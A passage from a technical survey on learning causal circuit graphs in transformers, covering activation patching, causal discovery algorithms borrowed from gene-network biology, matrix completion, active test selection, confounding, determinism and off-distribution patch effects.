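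GIES, the algorithm that Hill and colleagues compared with MRCL, uses the experimental measurements themselves. It adds arrows one at a time as long as the graph's fit to the data improves, then deletes arrows, then reverses them, and repeats the cycle until no change improves the fit. *Permutation-based Causal Inference Algorithms with Interventions* (2017) describes this procedure and proves that GIES can miss the right class of graphs even with unlimited data. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) tested GIES on simulated cells in which every gene had been suppressed once. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the correctness of the predicted edges more than their completeness, its score fell from 0.76 with 10 genes to 0.30 with 40. It did not finish on graphs of more than 80 genes, and 80 is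 only about half the number of heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small.

Much of this work is unnecessary in a transformer, because the order of computation fixes the direction of every possible edge in advance. The 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small form 24,180 ordered pairs. Removing those that run backwards, or that join two heads in the same layer, leaves 11,298. For each of these, we only need to find out whether the edge exists. The rule for A – B – C therefore adds nothing here, since we already know the directions it would infer from a tested edge.

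In theory, observational data could answer the remaining question too. An edge from *i* to *j* would exist exactly when the two remain dependent after accounting for every other component that comes before *j*. This requires three assumptions:

- **Causal sufficiency.** The graph includes every common cause of its components.
- **The Markov condition.** Once a component's direct causes are known, the other earlier components give no further information about it.
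- **Faithfulness.** Every independence in the data comes from a missing connection, and none from effects that happen to cancel or from variables that determine one another exactly.

Real networks violate these assumptions, most obviously because a component's activation is an exact function of earlier activations. Patching is therefore needed to establish whether edges exist, though not to find their directions.

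Mechanistic Validity's *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)* proposes running two classical algorithms on the activations of heads and MLPs and checking the resulting graph by patching. The PC script does not exist yet. NOTEARS fits linear equations under a constraint that rules out cycles. Imposing the layer order already rules them out, so the constraint becomes redundant and NOTEARS reduces to the same kind of lasso regression as CircuitLasso. The example command uses 40 prompts, far fewer than the number of components, so the result is ambiguous in the same way as CircuitLasso's was with SAE features.

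### From total effects to direct effects

Known effects can reveal more about other edges if the system is linear. Suppose each component is a weighted sum of earlier ones plus a part uⱼ that comes from outside the graph:

xⱼ = Σ bᵢⱼ·xᵢ + uⱼ

The weight bᵢⱼ is the direct effect of *i* on *j*. Let **B** be the matrix of these weights, with senders as rows and receivers as columns, and let x and u be row vectors. Then x = x**B** + u, which rearranges to x = u(I − **B**)⁻¹. Patching component *i* so that it rises by one has the same effect on later components as adding one to uᵢ, because nothing later feeds back into *i*. The matrix of total effects is therefore

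**T** = (I − **B**)⁻¹ = I + **B** + **B**² + **B**³ + …

Each power of **B** covers routes of one length, as in the series that Ameisen and colleagues used for attribution graphs. The sum ends when the routes reach the length of the longest path through the network. Solving for **B** runs the calculation in the other direction:

**B** = I − **T**⁻¹

Suppose patching shows that A has a total effect of 0.5 on component B and 0.6 on C, and that B has a total effect of 0.8 on C. The table of total effects is

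| Sender | on A | on B | on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top right entry of its inverse is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the direct effect of A on C is 0.2. The other 0.4 of the total effect of 0.6 goes through B.

The result is sensitive to measurement errors. If each of the three effects could be wrong by 0.05, the direct effect could be anywhere from 0.08 (0.55 − 0.55 × 0.85) to 0.31 (0.65 − 0.45 × 0.75). A threshold of 0.1 falls within that range, so the label would be uncertain. In a large matrix, many such errors combine.

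Brown, Morris and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on the regulatory network* by looking for an approximate inverse with few nonzero entries. They applied this method, inspre, to an experiment that suppressed 788 genes one at a time. About 131,000 gene pairs (21%) had a significant total effect, but the fitted graph had only 10,423 direct edges (1.7% of pairs). The shortest route between two genes with a significant total effect typically accounted for only 11% of that effect. In 4,183 pairs, the effect along the shortest route was larger than the total effect because other routes partly cancelled it. A total effect is therefore weak evidence for any particular chain of edges, at least in this fitted model.

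Biologists need the inverse because they usually cannot stop an effect from travelling through other genes. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) explains that when several variables are held fixed together, the effect of one travels only along routes that avoid the others. In the example, patching A while holding B at its original value would change C by 0.2 per unit of A. Path patching holds other components fixed in this way in a neural network and covers a whole row in one run, so the inverse saves no runs when the labels come from the receivers' own activations.

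The formula is more useful as a constraint on untested edges. If A affects C only through B, with a total effect of 0.6, the effects of A on B and of B on C must multiply to 0.6. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* applies looser constraints, on the sign and minimum size of total effects, to the whole graph. On measurements of proteins in human immune cells, adding some known effects led the method to identify others, such as the protein PKA inhibiting another, P38.

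### Missing rows, nonlinearity and thresholds

Inverting **T** requires all of its rows, and each row comes from patching a different component. If nobody has patched B in the example, the direct effect of A on C is known only as 0.6 − 0.5t, where t is the unknown effect of B on C. It is 0.2 if t is 0.8, zero if t is 1.2 and −0.4 if t is 2. Brown and colleagues list the same limitation for inspre, which needs an intervention on every gene and cannot use genes that were only observed.

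A missing row does not spoil the whole graph, however. Written out for one pair, the formula is

bᵢⱼ = tᵢⱼ − Σ bᵢₖ·tₖⱼ

where the sum covers the components *k* between *i* and *j*. The row for *k* matters only if *i* affects *k* directly. If direct effects are rare, a researcher could work out many of a sender's edges after patching that sender and the few components it feeds.

Nonlinearity is a bigger problem because it can make the formula report a direct effect where there is none. Suppose B copies A, and C equals B − 1 when B exceeds 1 and zero otherwise, so A affects C only through B. One patch raises A from 0 to 2, which raises B by 2 and C by 1, so the measured effects per unit of A are 1 on B and 0.5 on C. Another patch, from a different prompt pair, raises B from 0 to 1 and leaves C unchanged, so the measured effect of B on C is zero. The formula then gives A a direct effect on C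 of 0.5 − 1 × 0 = 0.5.

The formula is exact for very small changes around a single prompt, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a short distance. But the effects in **T** would then be gradients, which may differ greatly from the effects of full patches. Averaging over prompts adds further error, since the product of two averages is generally not the average of the products.

Some conclusions hold even in a nonlinear network. If patching A changes C but the direct connection between them has no effect, A must affect C through other components. If B is the only candidate, both A → B and B → C must exist. *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (2013) automates this kind of reasoning by turning the results of several experiments into logical constraints. Its procedure classifies each possible edge as present, absent or still unknown.

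Tests can also rule out untested edges when the effect being studied is on the network's output. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has two outgoing connections, one to the MLP of the same layer and one to the output. If neither matters to a behaviour, none of the head's 432 incoming connections can matter either, so two tests rule out 434 edges. ACDC works back from the output for this reason. As Barez and colleagues describe it, ACDC examines what lies upstream of an edge only if it keeps that edge, so a mistake near the output can remove a whole branch. Conmy and colleagues warn that methods built around a single measure of performance systematically miss components that work against the right answer, and the edges leading to those components could be lost too.

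Thresholds make it risky to infer one edge label from others. Suppose A affects B by 0.5, B affects C by 0.5, there is no direct connection from A to C, and the threshold is 0.3. Then A → B and B → C are edges, but A → C is not, because the total effect of A on C is only 0.25. Conversely, if A affects ten components by 0.2 each, and each of them affects C by 0.2, the total effect is 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so A → C is an edge even though none of the intermediate steps is. Hill and colleagues do not assume that their graphs are transitive, because biologists ignore many small effects.

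Strong edges A → B and B → C also don't imply that A affects C when the components are attention heads. Their outputs are vectors, so A can change B's output in one direction while C reads only a different direction.

### Filling in the table of effects

Matrix completion instead infers missing effects by assuming that the table of effects has low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same few patterns. In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. So if one sender affects X by 0.2 and Y by 0.4, and another affects X by 0.3, the second sender's effect on Y must be 0.6. An *n* × *n* table of rank *r* depends on r(2n − r) numbers. With 156 components and a rank of five, that is 1,535, compared with 11,298 possible effects.

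*Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) states the general problem as finding the lowest-rank table that agrees with every known entry. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so researchers usually minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. Each singular value measures the strength of one separate pattern in the table, and the rank is the number of singular values that are not zero.

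This method cannot fill in a row without any known entries, because a row of zeros, or a copy of another row, would fit just as well. Labels for effects on later components come in whole rows, so the missing entries are exactly of this kind. Matrix completion is better suited to effects on the output. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) describes a case in which the table has four blocks and one is missing:

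D ≈ C·A⁺·B

Here A holds the effects of some senders on some receivers, B holds the same senders' effects on the other receivers, C holds the other senders' effects on the first receivers, D is the missing block, and A⁺ is a generalised inverse of A. The formula is exact if A has the same rank as the whole table. A researcher could then measure each new sender's effects on a few receivers and calculate the rest.

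In a feed-forward network, the low-rank assumption can only apply to the part of the effect table that the layer order allows. Suppose every component affects every later one by exactly 1. A table of ones fits these effects and has rank one if the impossible backward effects are left blank, but filling them in with zeros raises the rank to 155. The complete total-effect matrix **T** also can't have low rank, because it always has an inverse.

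Even that part may not have low rank, and no known study has measured its rank for the components of a language model. The nearest evidence concerns weights and activations. *Talking Heads* (2024) examined one example each of a head reading from an earlier head through its query, key and value inputs. The query and value signals used only one or two dimensions of the residual stream, but the study did not find this for the key signal. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports that the query, key and value activations of large pretrained models, including Llama 70B, vary mainly along a few directions. Neither result shows that different senders have similar patterns of effects. Two heads can communicate along a single direction even if every other pair uses a different one.

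The method could also fail on sparse circuits. If no two of a circuit's 68 edges shared a sender or a receiver, the table would have a rank of 68, and no edge would help to predict another. Completion would work better if a few hubs accounted for most of the effects. An easy first test would be to calculate the singular values of Kendiukhov's table for Geneformer, though Geneformer is a model of cells, not language.

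### How many experiments are necessary

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments are needed to identify a causal graph with N variables. They assume that there are no hidden common causes or cycles, and that each experiment reveals every independence without error. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough and, in the worst case, necessary. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂(N) + 1 are enough. For 156 variables, that means 8 experiments instead of 155.

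The saving comes from testing many pairs together. Randomising half of the variables tests the direction of every connection between that half and the other. The next experiment splits each half again, and so on until some experiment has separated every pair. Eberhardt and colleagues also calculated the number for a limit of k variables per experiment:

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k)·log₂(k)

This gives about 34 experiments for 156 variables and a limit of 13, the number of heads and MLPs in one layer of GPT-2 small.

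These figures do not carry over directly to patching. Most of the experiments are for finding the directions of edges, which a transformer's layer order already provides. To determine whether an edge exists, Eberhardt and colleagues need only a test in which neither variable is randomised, and observational data alone provide one for every pair. Under their assumptions, a network with a known order would need no interventions.

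An experiment in this theory is also much larger than a patching run. If 78 components vary together, the change in each later component can combine as many as 78 effects. Separating these effects takes at least 78 runs, even in a linear network, unless most of them are zero. Eight experiments of this size would take about 600 runs per prompt pair, while patching the components one by one takes 155.

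When there may be hidden common causes, *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (2012) proves that a linear model is fully determined if at least one experiment for every ordered pair of variables intervenes on the first and leaves the second free. If any pair lacks such an experiment, two different models can fit all the results. In a feed-forward network, only pairs whose first component comes before the second need testing, but patching one component at a time still means patching every component that has another after it. Patching fewer requires a further assumption, such as that similar pairs have similar labels, that edges are rare or that the table of effects has low rank.

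### Choosing the next patch

If there are too few runs to patch everything, the order of the tests matters. A simple rule is to test the edge whose label is most uncertain. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no label with probability p is its entropy:

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

An edge with a 0.5 probability of being in the circuit has an entropy of one bit. At a probability of 0.002, roughly the share of all edges that belong to the 68-edge circuit, the entropy is only 0.02 bits, so testing the edge will probably reveal little.

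This rule requires probabilities, which MRCL does not provide. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (Han, Vo and Brown, 2025) calculates them for gene networks. Its method, IBCD, starts from the measured total effects and gives each possible edge a prior probability that depends partly on how strongly the two genes are correlated in unaltered cells. It then uses **T** = (I − **B**)⁻¹ to estimate the probability that each direct effect is larger than a small threshold. Han and colleagues applied IBCD to 521 genes and suggest using such probabilities to prioritise further experiments. But like inspre, IBCD needs an intervention on every variable, so it can show which edges to measure more precisely but not which unpatched component to try first.

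An uncertain label is also not always informative. Suppose two models fit the existing labels equally well. For one untested edge, both give a probability of 0.5, so the result cannot show which model is better. For another, one model gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average is again 0.5, but the result will favour one model and so improve the predictions for other edges. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) scores each edge by the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The first edge scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits and the second scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

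*Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps* (2026) adapts BALD to choose which biological neurons to stimulate with light. Each stimulation shows which of N other neurons respond, so there are 2ᴺ possible results, too many to average over. The study therefore uses the variance of the model's estimates instead of their entropy. Patching a component and reading all the later ones raises the same problem, because one run can produce thousands of labels. A researcher could use variance here too, and patch the component whose whole row of labels is expected to reduce it most.

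Another approach is to score all components with a method that takes little compute, then patch those with the highest scores. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AtP* on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They ranked attention components or neurons by gradient score, then patched them one at a time in that order. A misleadingly high score wastes one run, but a component may never be tested if its score is misleadingly low.

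Kramár and colleagues found that some scores were too low because attention was saturated, and others because direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. Suppose a component raises the readout by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the score is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is ten times too small. To reduce this problem, they recalculate the scores with the gradient through one layer blocked, repeat this for every layer, and average the absolute values. Blocking a layer that carries much of the indirect effect disrupts the cancellation. The procedure needs one backward pass per layer.

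Kramár and colleagues found that gradient screening identified the most important components with less computation than any of the group-patching methods they tested. One of those methods patches a block of components and tests its members individually only if the block has a large effect. If one of 1,024 components matters, this method would find it in 64 runs, using 32 to test blocks of 32 components and 32 to test the members of one block.

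Group patching was more useful for checking what the screen had missed. After setting aside the components with the highest scores, Kramár and colleagues repeatedly patched random subsets of the others. For each component, they compared the average effect of subsets that included it with that of subsets that did not. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a confidence level such as 99%, on the largest effect the screen could have missed. In one example with 1,024 components set aside, they found the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, where the screen had missed nothing large, the limit kept falling as they ran more tests.

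The check is efficient because every run gives information about all the remaining components. But it assumes that the effect of patching a set is close to the sum of its members' separate effects, which is false when components interact strongly. Kramár and colleagues tested the check on components, but the same steps should work for connections, using EAP scores for the screen and random sets of low-scoring connections for the check.

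Zhang and Wang suggest screening all heads with gradients, using their reliability score to flag doubtful estimates, and applying the second-derivative correction only to those. A researcher could also patch the flagged heads, including some whose low gradient estimates would put them last in a ranking.

### How the choice of tests biases the labels

Screening aims to find the largest effects, whereas a learner has to predict the label of every pair. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) draws the same distinction for laboratory experiments, between Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best result, and active learning, which tries to learn how results vary across all conditions. Some methods balance these two goals. *Automated Discovery of Pairwise Interactions from Unstructured Data* (2024) treats pairs of biological interventions as entries in a partly filled matrix and chooses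 tests with an algorithm that weighs the chance of a discovery against the information gained.

The pilot study by Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri shows how much a screen can distort the labels in a real network. They counted how many pairs had a statistically significant influence in each of four groups of 50.

| How they chose the pairs | Significant pairs out of 50 | Average influence |
|---|---|---|
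| Highest correlation between patch effects | 50 | 0.373 |
| Highest partial correlation | 45 | 0.305 |
| At random | 29 | 0.122 |
| Lowest-ranked by correlation | 33 | 0.102 |

If every pair with a significant influence were labeled an edge, a learner trained on the top group would see 50 edges and no non-edges. It could predict "edge" for every pair and make no training errors, although only 58% of random pairs had a significant influence. Adding the lowest-ranked pairs would still leave edges overrepresented, since two-thirds of those pairs were significant too.

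The bias affects more than the share of edges. Suppose a researcher tests only connections with high gradient scores. Connections through saturated attention tend to have low scores, so the training data will contain few of them, and the learner cannot learn that some are strong. Testing more of the highest-scoring connections would not help. Zhang and colleagues had a related problem when they based Guided-AP's correction on the neurons with the largest scores.

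Weighting can correct the bias if every pair had some chance of selection. Pairs that were less likely to be tested get more weight, as in Asiaee's adaptive sampling. Suppose a researcher tests the 1,000 highest-scoring connections in GPT-2 small and a random 500 of the other 31,000. Each randomly chosen connection gets a weight of 62, because it represents 62 connections, and each of the top 1,000 gets a weight of 1. Without the random tests, the other 31,000 connections would have had no chance of selection, and weighting could not correct the bias.

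If 500 random tests find no edges, the researcher can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.6% of the remaining connections are edges. That could still leave 185 edges undiscovered, even though the whole circuit may have only 68. Kramár and colleagues' random subsets can rule out large missed effects with far fewer runs, but they do not give the learner examples of ordinary non-edges. A researcher training a learner would therefore need both kinds of test and a record of how each pair was chosen.

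## Hidden common causes and deterministic activations

Recorded activations can mislead a learner because two components often vary together even when neither affects the other. Biologists face this problem when an unmeasured factor affects two genes. A researcher can record every activation in a neural network, but most graphs omit most of them, and any omitted activation can act as a hidden common cause.

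### Where confounding comes from

Asiaee describes a network as a causal model in which only the prompt is random. The prompt determines the first layer's activations, which determine the second layer's, and so on. The prompt is therefore the only source of variation in every component. A recipe might activate one feature for food and another for commands such as "stir", and the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

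Suppose an early signal U has a variance of 4, and two later components both copy it:

A = U + E₁ and B = U + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are independent and each has a variance of 1. They represent parts of the prompt that affect only one of the two components. A and B each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is the variance of U, so

correlation = 4 / √(5 × 5) = 0.8

A regression would predict that raising A by one raises B by 0.8. If a researcher patched A, B would not change at all.

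If U is in the graph, the researcher can compare prompts on which U has the same value. Only E₁ and E₂ then vary, and the correlation disappears. But suppose an SAE captures 85% of U's variance and leaves the rest, a variance of 0.6, in its reconstruction error. If the two parts are independent, A and B still share the missing part when the captured part is held fixed, and their correlation is 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38. If the SAE misses only 1%, the correlation falls to about 0.04. Marks and colleagues reported that their SAEs missed between 1% and 15% of the variance, but those figures describe whole activations, and an SAE with a small overall error could still miss one particular signal completely.

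The error also contains information that the network uses. Marks and colleagues severely disrupted Pythia-70M when they removed the error terms from its residual stream, but did less damage when they removed those of the attention and MLP outputs. Engels and colleagues could predict substantial parts of the error from the original activation (cited in Duan, 2026, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*). The error can therefore vary systematically with the features in the graph.

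Guo and colleagues measured how much omitted variables distort a regression of a model's output on a single feature. For a typical feature, the omitted-variable term was 41–59% as large as the regression slope, depending on the model.

### Recording a whole layer

In principle, a researcher can block earlier common causes by recording the full state of one layer. Later components depend on the prompt only through this state, so once the state is known, earlier signals provide no further information about them.

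To find out from recordings whether a feature in layer 5 affects a component in layer 8, a researcher would compare prompts that differ in that feature but match in the rest of layer 5's state. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token, so a 20-token prompt has a state of 15,360 numbers. Two natural prompts will almost never differ in only one direction of that state. A regression could adjust for the other differences, but even a linear one would need more than 15,360 prompts to have a unique solution without a penalty.

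A graph of selected features lacks even this theoretical protection. Meherab and colleagues found 226 to 260 arrows, depending on the dataset, among 64 features of one layer in GPT-2 Medium. The SAE calculates all 64 from the same activation vector, so this vector is a common cause of every pair. The SAE also creates some dependence by keeping only the 13 strongest of its 256 features on each example and setting the others to zero. When one feature becomes stronger, it can push another out of the top 13. The fitted graph may include an arrow for this competition, which happens in the SAE and not in GPT-2.

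Marks and colleagues add the reconstruction error to the graph, which restores the full state if the graph also includes all the SAE's features. The researcher has to use the whole error vector, because a summary such as its length would discard most of the information. According to *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in interpretability research, one of the most common assumptions in work with SAEs is that the SAE captures every causally relevant feature.

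### The link from "hunger/thirst" to "-self"

CircuitLasso, which uses regression to predict each feature from those of the previous layer, produced a likely example of confounding in GPT-2 small. It linked a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 feature for words ending in "-self". *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* calls this link spurious and suggests that the two concepts often occurred in the same sentences of the dataset.

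CircuitLasso's use of sentence averages probably contributed to the problem. One sentence in the dataset is "He said that himself was hungry." The "-self" feature has a strength of 1.35 on "himself" and zero on every other token, which gives an average of 0.17 over eight tokens. The average does not show where the feature was active. If the hunger feature is active on "hungry", both features have positive averages, and the sentence adds to the correlation between them. But GPT-2 processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so nothing at "hungry" can affect activations at "himself".

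A regression on separate tokens could exclude such impossible effects by using only senders at the same or an earlier position. It would still find a correlation in sentences where the hungry person comes first, even if the features had no effect on each other. CircuitLasso's penalty removes weak links, whatever their origin, but a correlation as strong as the 0.8 between A and B would probably survive it unless U was also in the regression.

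No patch has confirmed that the link is spurious. The paper's judgement rests on the meanings of the two features, and its edge ablations set coefficients to zero in the fitted equations, not in GPT-2. Meanings are an unreliable guide to the network's real edges. For example, the paper also describes a link from a feature for eating to one for hunger as apparently backwards, because people usually feel hungry before they eat. But a language model that has read about a meal may well use this information to represent hunger, so the link could be real.

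### When one activation determines another

Confounding creates correlations between components that have no edge between them. Determinism, meaning that every activation is an exact function of earlier ones, can make components that do have an edge look independent.

Algorithms such as PC treat an independence as proof of a missing connection, which relies on the faithfulness assumption, and determinism breaks that assumption. Take the chain A → B → C, with B = 2A and C = B + E, where E is an independent signal. Patching A or B changes C. But once A is known, B is fixed and gives no further information about C, so PC removes the connection between B and C. Once B is known, A gives no further information either, so PC also removes any connection between A and C, leaving C with no connections. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023) use a chain of this kind in *Causal discovery for time series from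 multiple datasets with latent contexts* to show that PC is unreliable when some variables determine others.

No causal graph fits these independences, so a different algorithm would not solve the problem. If A separated B from C and B separated A from C in a causal graph, C would have no connection to either. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Factored space models*, using a list of numbers, their mean and a third variable that depends on the mean. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about circuits, applies the argument to neural networks and concludes that no faithful graph of their activations exists. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) notes that faithfulness can also fail when variables matter only in combination.

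In a transformer, a component rarely depends on just one earlier component, so recordings of a few components will not usually show an exact relationship. They look noisy because the graph leaves out other causes, and leaving those causes out allows confounding. In the example with U, a researcher who holds U fixed can still see whether B follows the remaining variation in A, which comes from E₁. But in a network, E₁ is also a function of the prompt. If the researcher adds enough components to the graph to determine both U and E₁, holding those components fixed also fixes A, so the recordings cannot show whether A affects B.

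### Proposed remedies for determinism

*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several older approaches. One approach removes every variable that other variables determine. In a neural network, this would remove every component, since the prompt determines them all. Another approach adds tests that detect when two variables carry the same information about a third. According to the paper, none of these methods allows for hidden common causes.

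Another option is to group variables. According to *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), faithfulness can fail among the numbers inside a vector but still hold between whole vectors. This is a reason to treat an attention head's output as one node instead of 64 separate ones (a head's internal vector in GPT-2 small has 64 numbers). But grouping does not help when one whole vector determines another, as one layer's full state determines the next layer's.

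Garrabrant and colleagues replace the causal graph with a factored space model, which treats every variable as a function of independent background factors. A variable's history is the set of factors it depends on. Suppose the factors are two coin flips, P is the result of the first, Q is the result of the second, and R is whether they match. Then P's history contains only the first flip, Q's contains only the second, and R's contains both.

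Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. P and Q are independent in this sense, but P and R are not. If the second coin is fair, P and R happen to be statistically independent, but they would be dependent if it were biased. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that structural independence is equivalent to statistical independence under every possible set of probabilities for the factors. The theorem also covers independence given other variables, because histories change with what is known. For example, once we know that the coins match, the first coin's history includes both coins.

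Unlike a graph, this framework can describe the chain in which B = 2A. One factor determines A and B, and a second determines E. Once A is known, B has an empty history, so B is independent of C, which matches the data. But A and B have the same history, so the researcher still has to patch B to find out whether C takes its input from A or B.

Factored space models face two further obstacles when applied to language models. The theory covers only variables with a finite number of values, whereas activations are continuous. It also requires independent factors, but the words of a prompt depend on one another. A researcher can always treat the whole prompt as a single factor, but then every component that varies has the same history. Garrabrant and colleagues mention interpretability as a possible application but do not develop it. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* also suggests causal spaces,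 which define causal effects without the researcher having to choose the variables first.

### What patching repairs

Patching solves both problems for the pairs a researcher tests. Setting A to a chosen value overrides all of its usual causes, including U. The researcher compares two runs on the same prompt, one with the patch and one without, so U and E₂ have the same values in both. B does not change, so the researcher correctly labels the pair "no edge" without needing to know that U exists.

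This comparison is cleaner than most experiments in biology, where researchers usually cannot measure the same cell with and without an intervention. Patching also creates variation that a deterministic network does not produce on its own. In the chain, B always equals 2A on natural prompts, but a patch can raise B without changing A. C then changes, which shows that B affects it. If the researcher instead changes A and holds B at its original value, C stays the same, so A has no direct effect on C. However, the patched states may never occur on natural prompts, which can also make the label misleading.

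Patching an SAE feature leaves another ambiguity. The researcher changes the activation *h* by adding a multiple α of the feature's direction v_f:

h′ = h + α·v_f

Other features have directions that overlap with v_f. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) note in *Look Before You Steer* that the edit also shifts another feature *g* by about α·c, where c is the cosine similarity between the two directions. For example, if α is 4 and c is 0.3, the edit shifts *g* by about 1.2. A later component that responds to *g* but not to *f* will still change, so the pair of *f* and that component may get the label "edge". The label is correct for an edit along this direction, but it does not show that the later component uses the concept *f* represents.

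Khan and colleagues found indirect evidence that overlap matters. They added the directions of individual features to several models and recorded the smallest amount that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours generally required a smaller amount. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required amount was −0.55 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, but only about −0.2 in two layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that adding a feature's direction also raises the activations of neighbouring features that promote refusal, but they did not measure those activations.

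Duan added the directions of 300 features in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably. In GPT-2 small, features with more crowded directions changed more later features, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M, predictions of this count from the geometry of the directions had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the measured counts. So crowding does not explain these changes in every model.

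A researcher can prevent a patch from shifting one neighbour by removing the part of v_f that overlaps with it, but cannot do this for every neighbour. The residual stream of Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so a direction can be perpendicular to at most 511 independent others, and each dictionary has 32,768 features. Patching a whole attention head avoids the problem because the network computes the head's output separately before adding it to the stream.

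### Whether labels can teach a learner to reject confounded pairs

Patching corrects the labels of tested pairs, but the learner must still classify untested correlations as causal or not. It can learn to do this only if confounded pairs look different from real edges and the tested non-edges include enough confounded pairs.

The example with A and B fails the first condition if the learner sees only scatter plots. Suppose that in another pair, B does depend on A:

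B = 0.8A + E₃

If E₃ has a variance of 1.8, B again has a variance of 5 (0.64 × 5 + 1.8), and its correlation with A is again 0.8. If all the signals are normally distributed, the two pairs have exactly the same scatter plot, so the learner has to give them the same score, however many labels it has. But raising A by one raises B by 0.8 in this pair and has no effect on B in the confounded pair.

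Weights and gradients can help separate real edges from pairs that are correlated only because of a common cause. Suppose a graph has 1,000 strongly correlated pairs, of which 200 are edges and 800 are confounded. If 90% of the edges but only 10% of the confounded pairs have a large connection weight, selecting the pairs with large weights gives 180 edges and 80 confounded pairs, which raises the share of edges from 20% to 69%. Token order could also help, since a sender that is active only at later tokens than the receiver cannot have affected it.

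Some weight-based measures are less useful, such as the similarity between the directions in which two features write to the residual stream. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) explains that a high similarity does not show that the earlier feature affects the later one, or even that both are active on the same tokens. Two earlier features can also activate a later one together when each has low similarity to it. Similarity may still help a learner recognise labels that come from overlapping directions, if the learner also receives other information about the pair.

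The choice of tests determines whether the second condition holds. Suppose the same graph also has 99,000 uncorrelated pairs, none of which are edges. Of 500 randomly chosen tests, only about five will be on strongly correlated pairs, typically one edge and four confounded pairs. That is too few for the learner to distinguish edges from confounded pairs. If all the tested non-edges are uncorrelated pairs, the learner may classify every strongly correlated pair as an edge, which would be wrong for 800 of the 1,000.

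The researcher could instead use half of the 500 tests on strongly correlated pairs. About 50 of these pairs would be edges and 200 would be confounded, which is enough to compare the weights and gradients of the two groups.

No known study has tested whether patch labels can teach a learner to reject confounded pairs in a neural network. In Lagemann and colleagues' simulations, a learner given labels predicted total effects much better than correlation did. But part of this advantage may come from recognising the direction of an effect, which in a transformer is already known from the order of the layers.

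Duan's experiment comes closest on real networks. For each model, Duan trained a regression on the measured effects of some features and used it to predict the effects of others. Its inputs included the features' directions, how often they were active with other features, and their direct effects on the output. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of later features that changed was 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B.

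A learner can therefore use intervention labels to infer something about untested interventions. But Duan predicted how many later features would change, not which ones, so the learner did not have to separate individual edges from confounded pairs. The best single predictor of that number was crowding in GPT-2 small, but it was the direct effect on the output in Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B. A learner trained on patches from one model would probably need new labels before it could work on another.

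## Patches that push the network outside its normal activations

When a researcher patches B alone in the chain where B is always twice A, the network enters a state it never reaches on ordinary inputs. Later components may respond to this off-distribution state in ways they never do on real prompts, and the label will then describe a connection the network does not normally use.

### How two normal states combine into an abnormal one

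*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a circle. Suppose a layer's state consists of two numbers and always lies within a distance r of a centre. Relative to that centre, one input gives the state (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Copying the first number from the first state into the second gives (r, r). Each number is normal on its own, but the new state is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge of the circle.

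Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual coordinates can push a network outside its natural set of states unless that set contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, if one feature is active only in English text and another only in French, patching the French feature into an English prompt activates both together. The proof shows that some patches push the network outside the set, but it doesn't show that most do.

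Grant and colleagues altered the activations of language models in three ways and measured how far the results were from natural activations. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added the difference between the average activations of two conditions, using 100 contexts and four token positions in each layer. In layer 25 of the same model, they replaced 2,000 activations with sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions. In a Llama-based model with seven billion parameters, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction along which swapping activations between two prompts changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. To measure distance, they used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural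 activations was.

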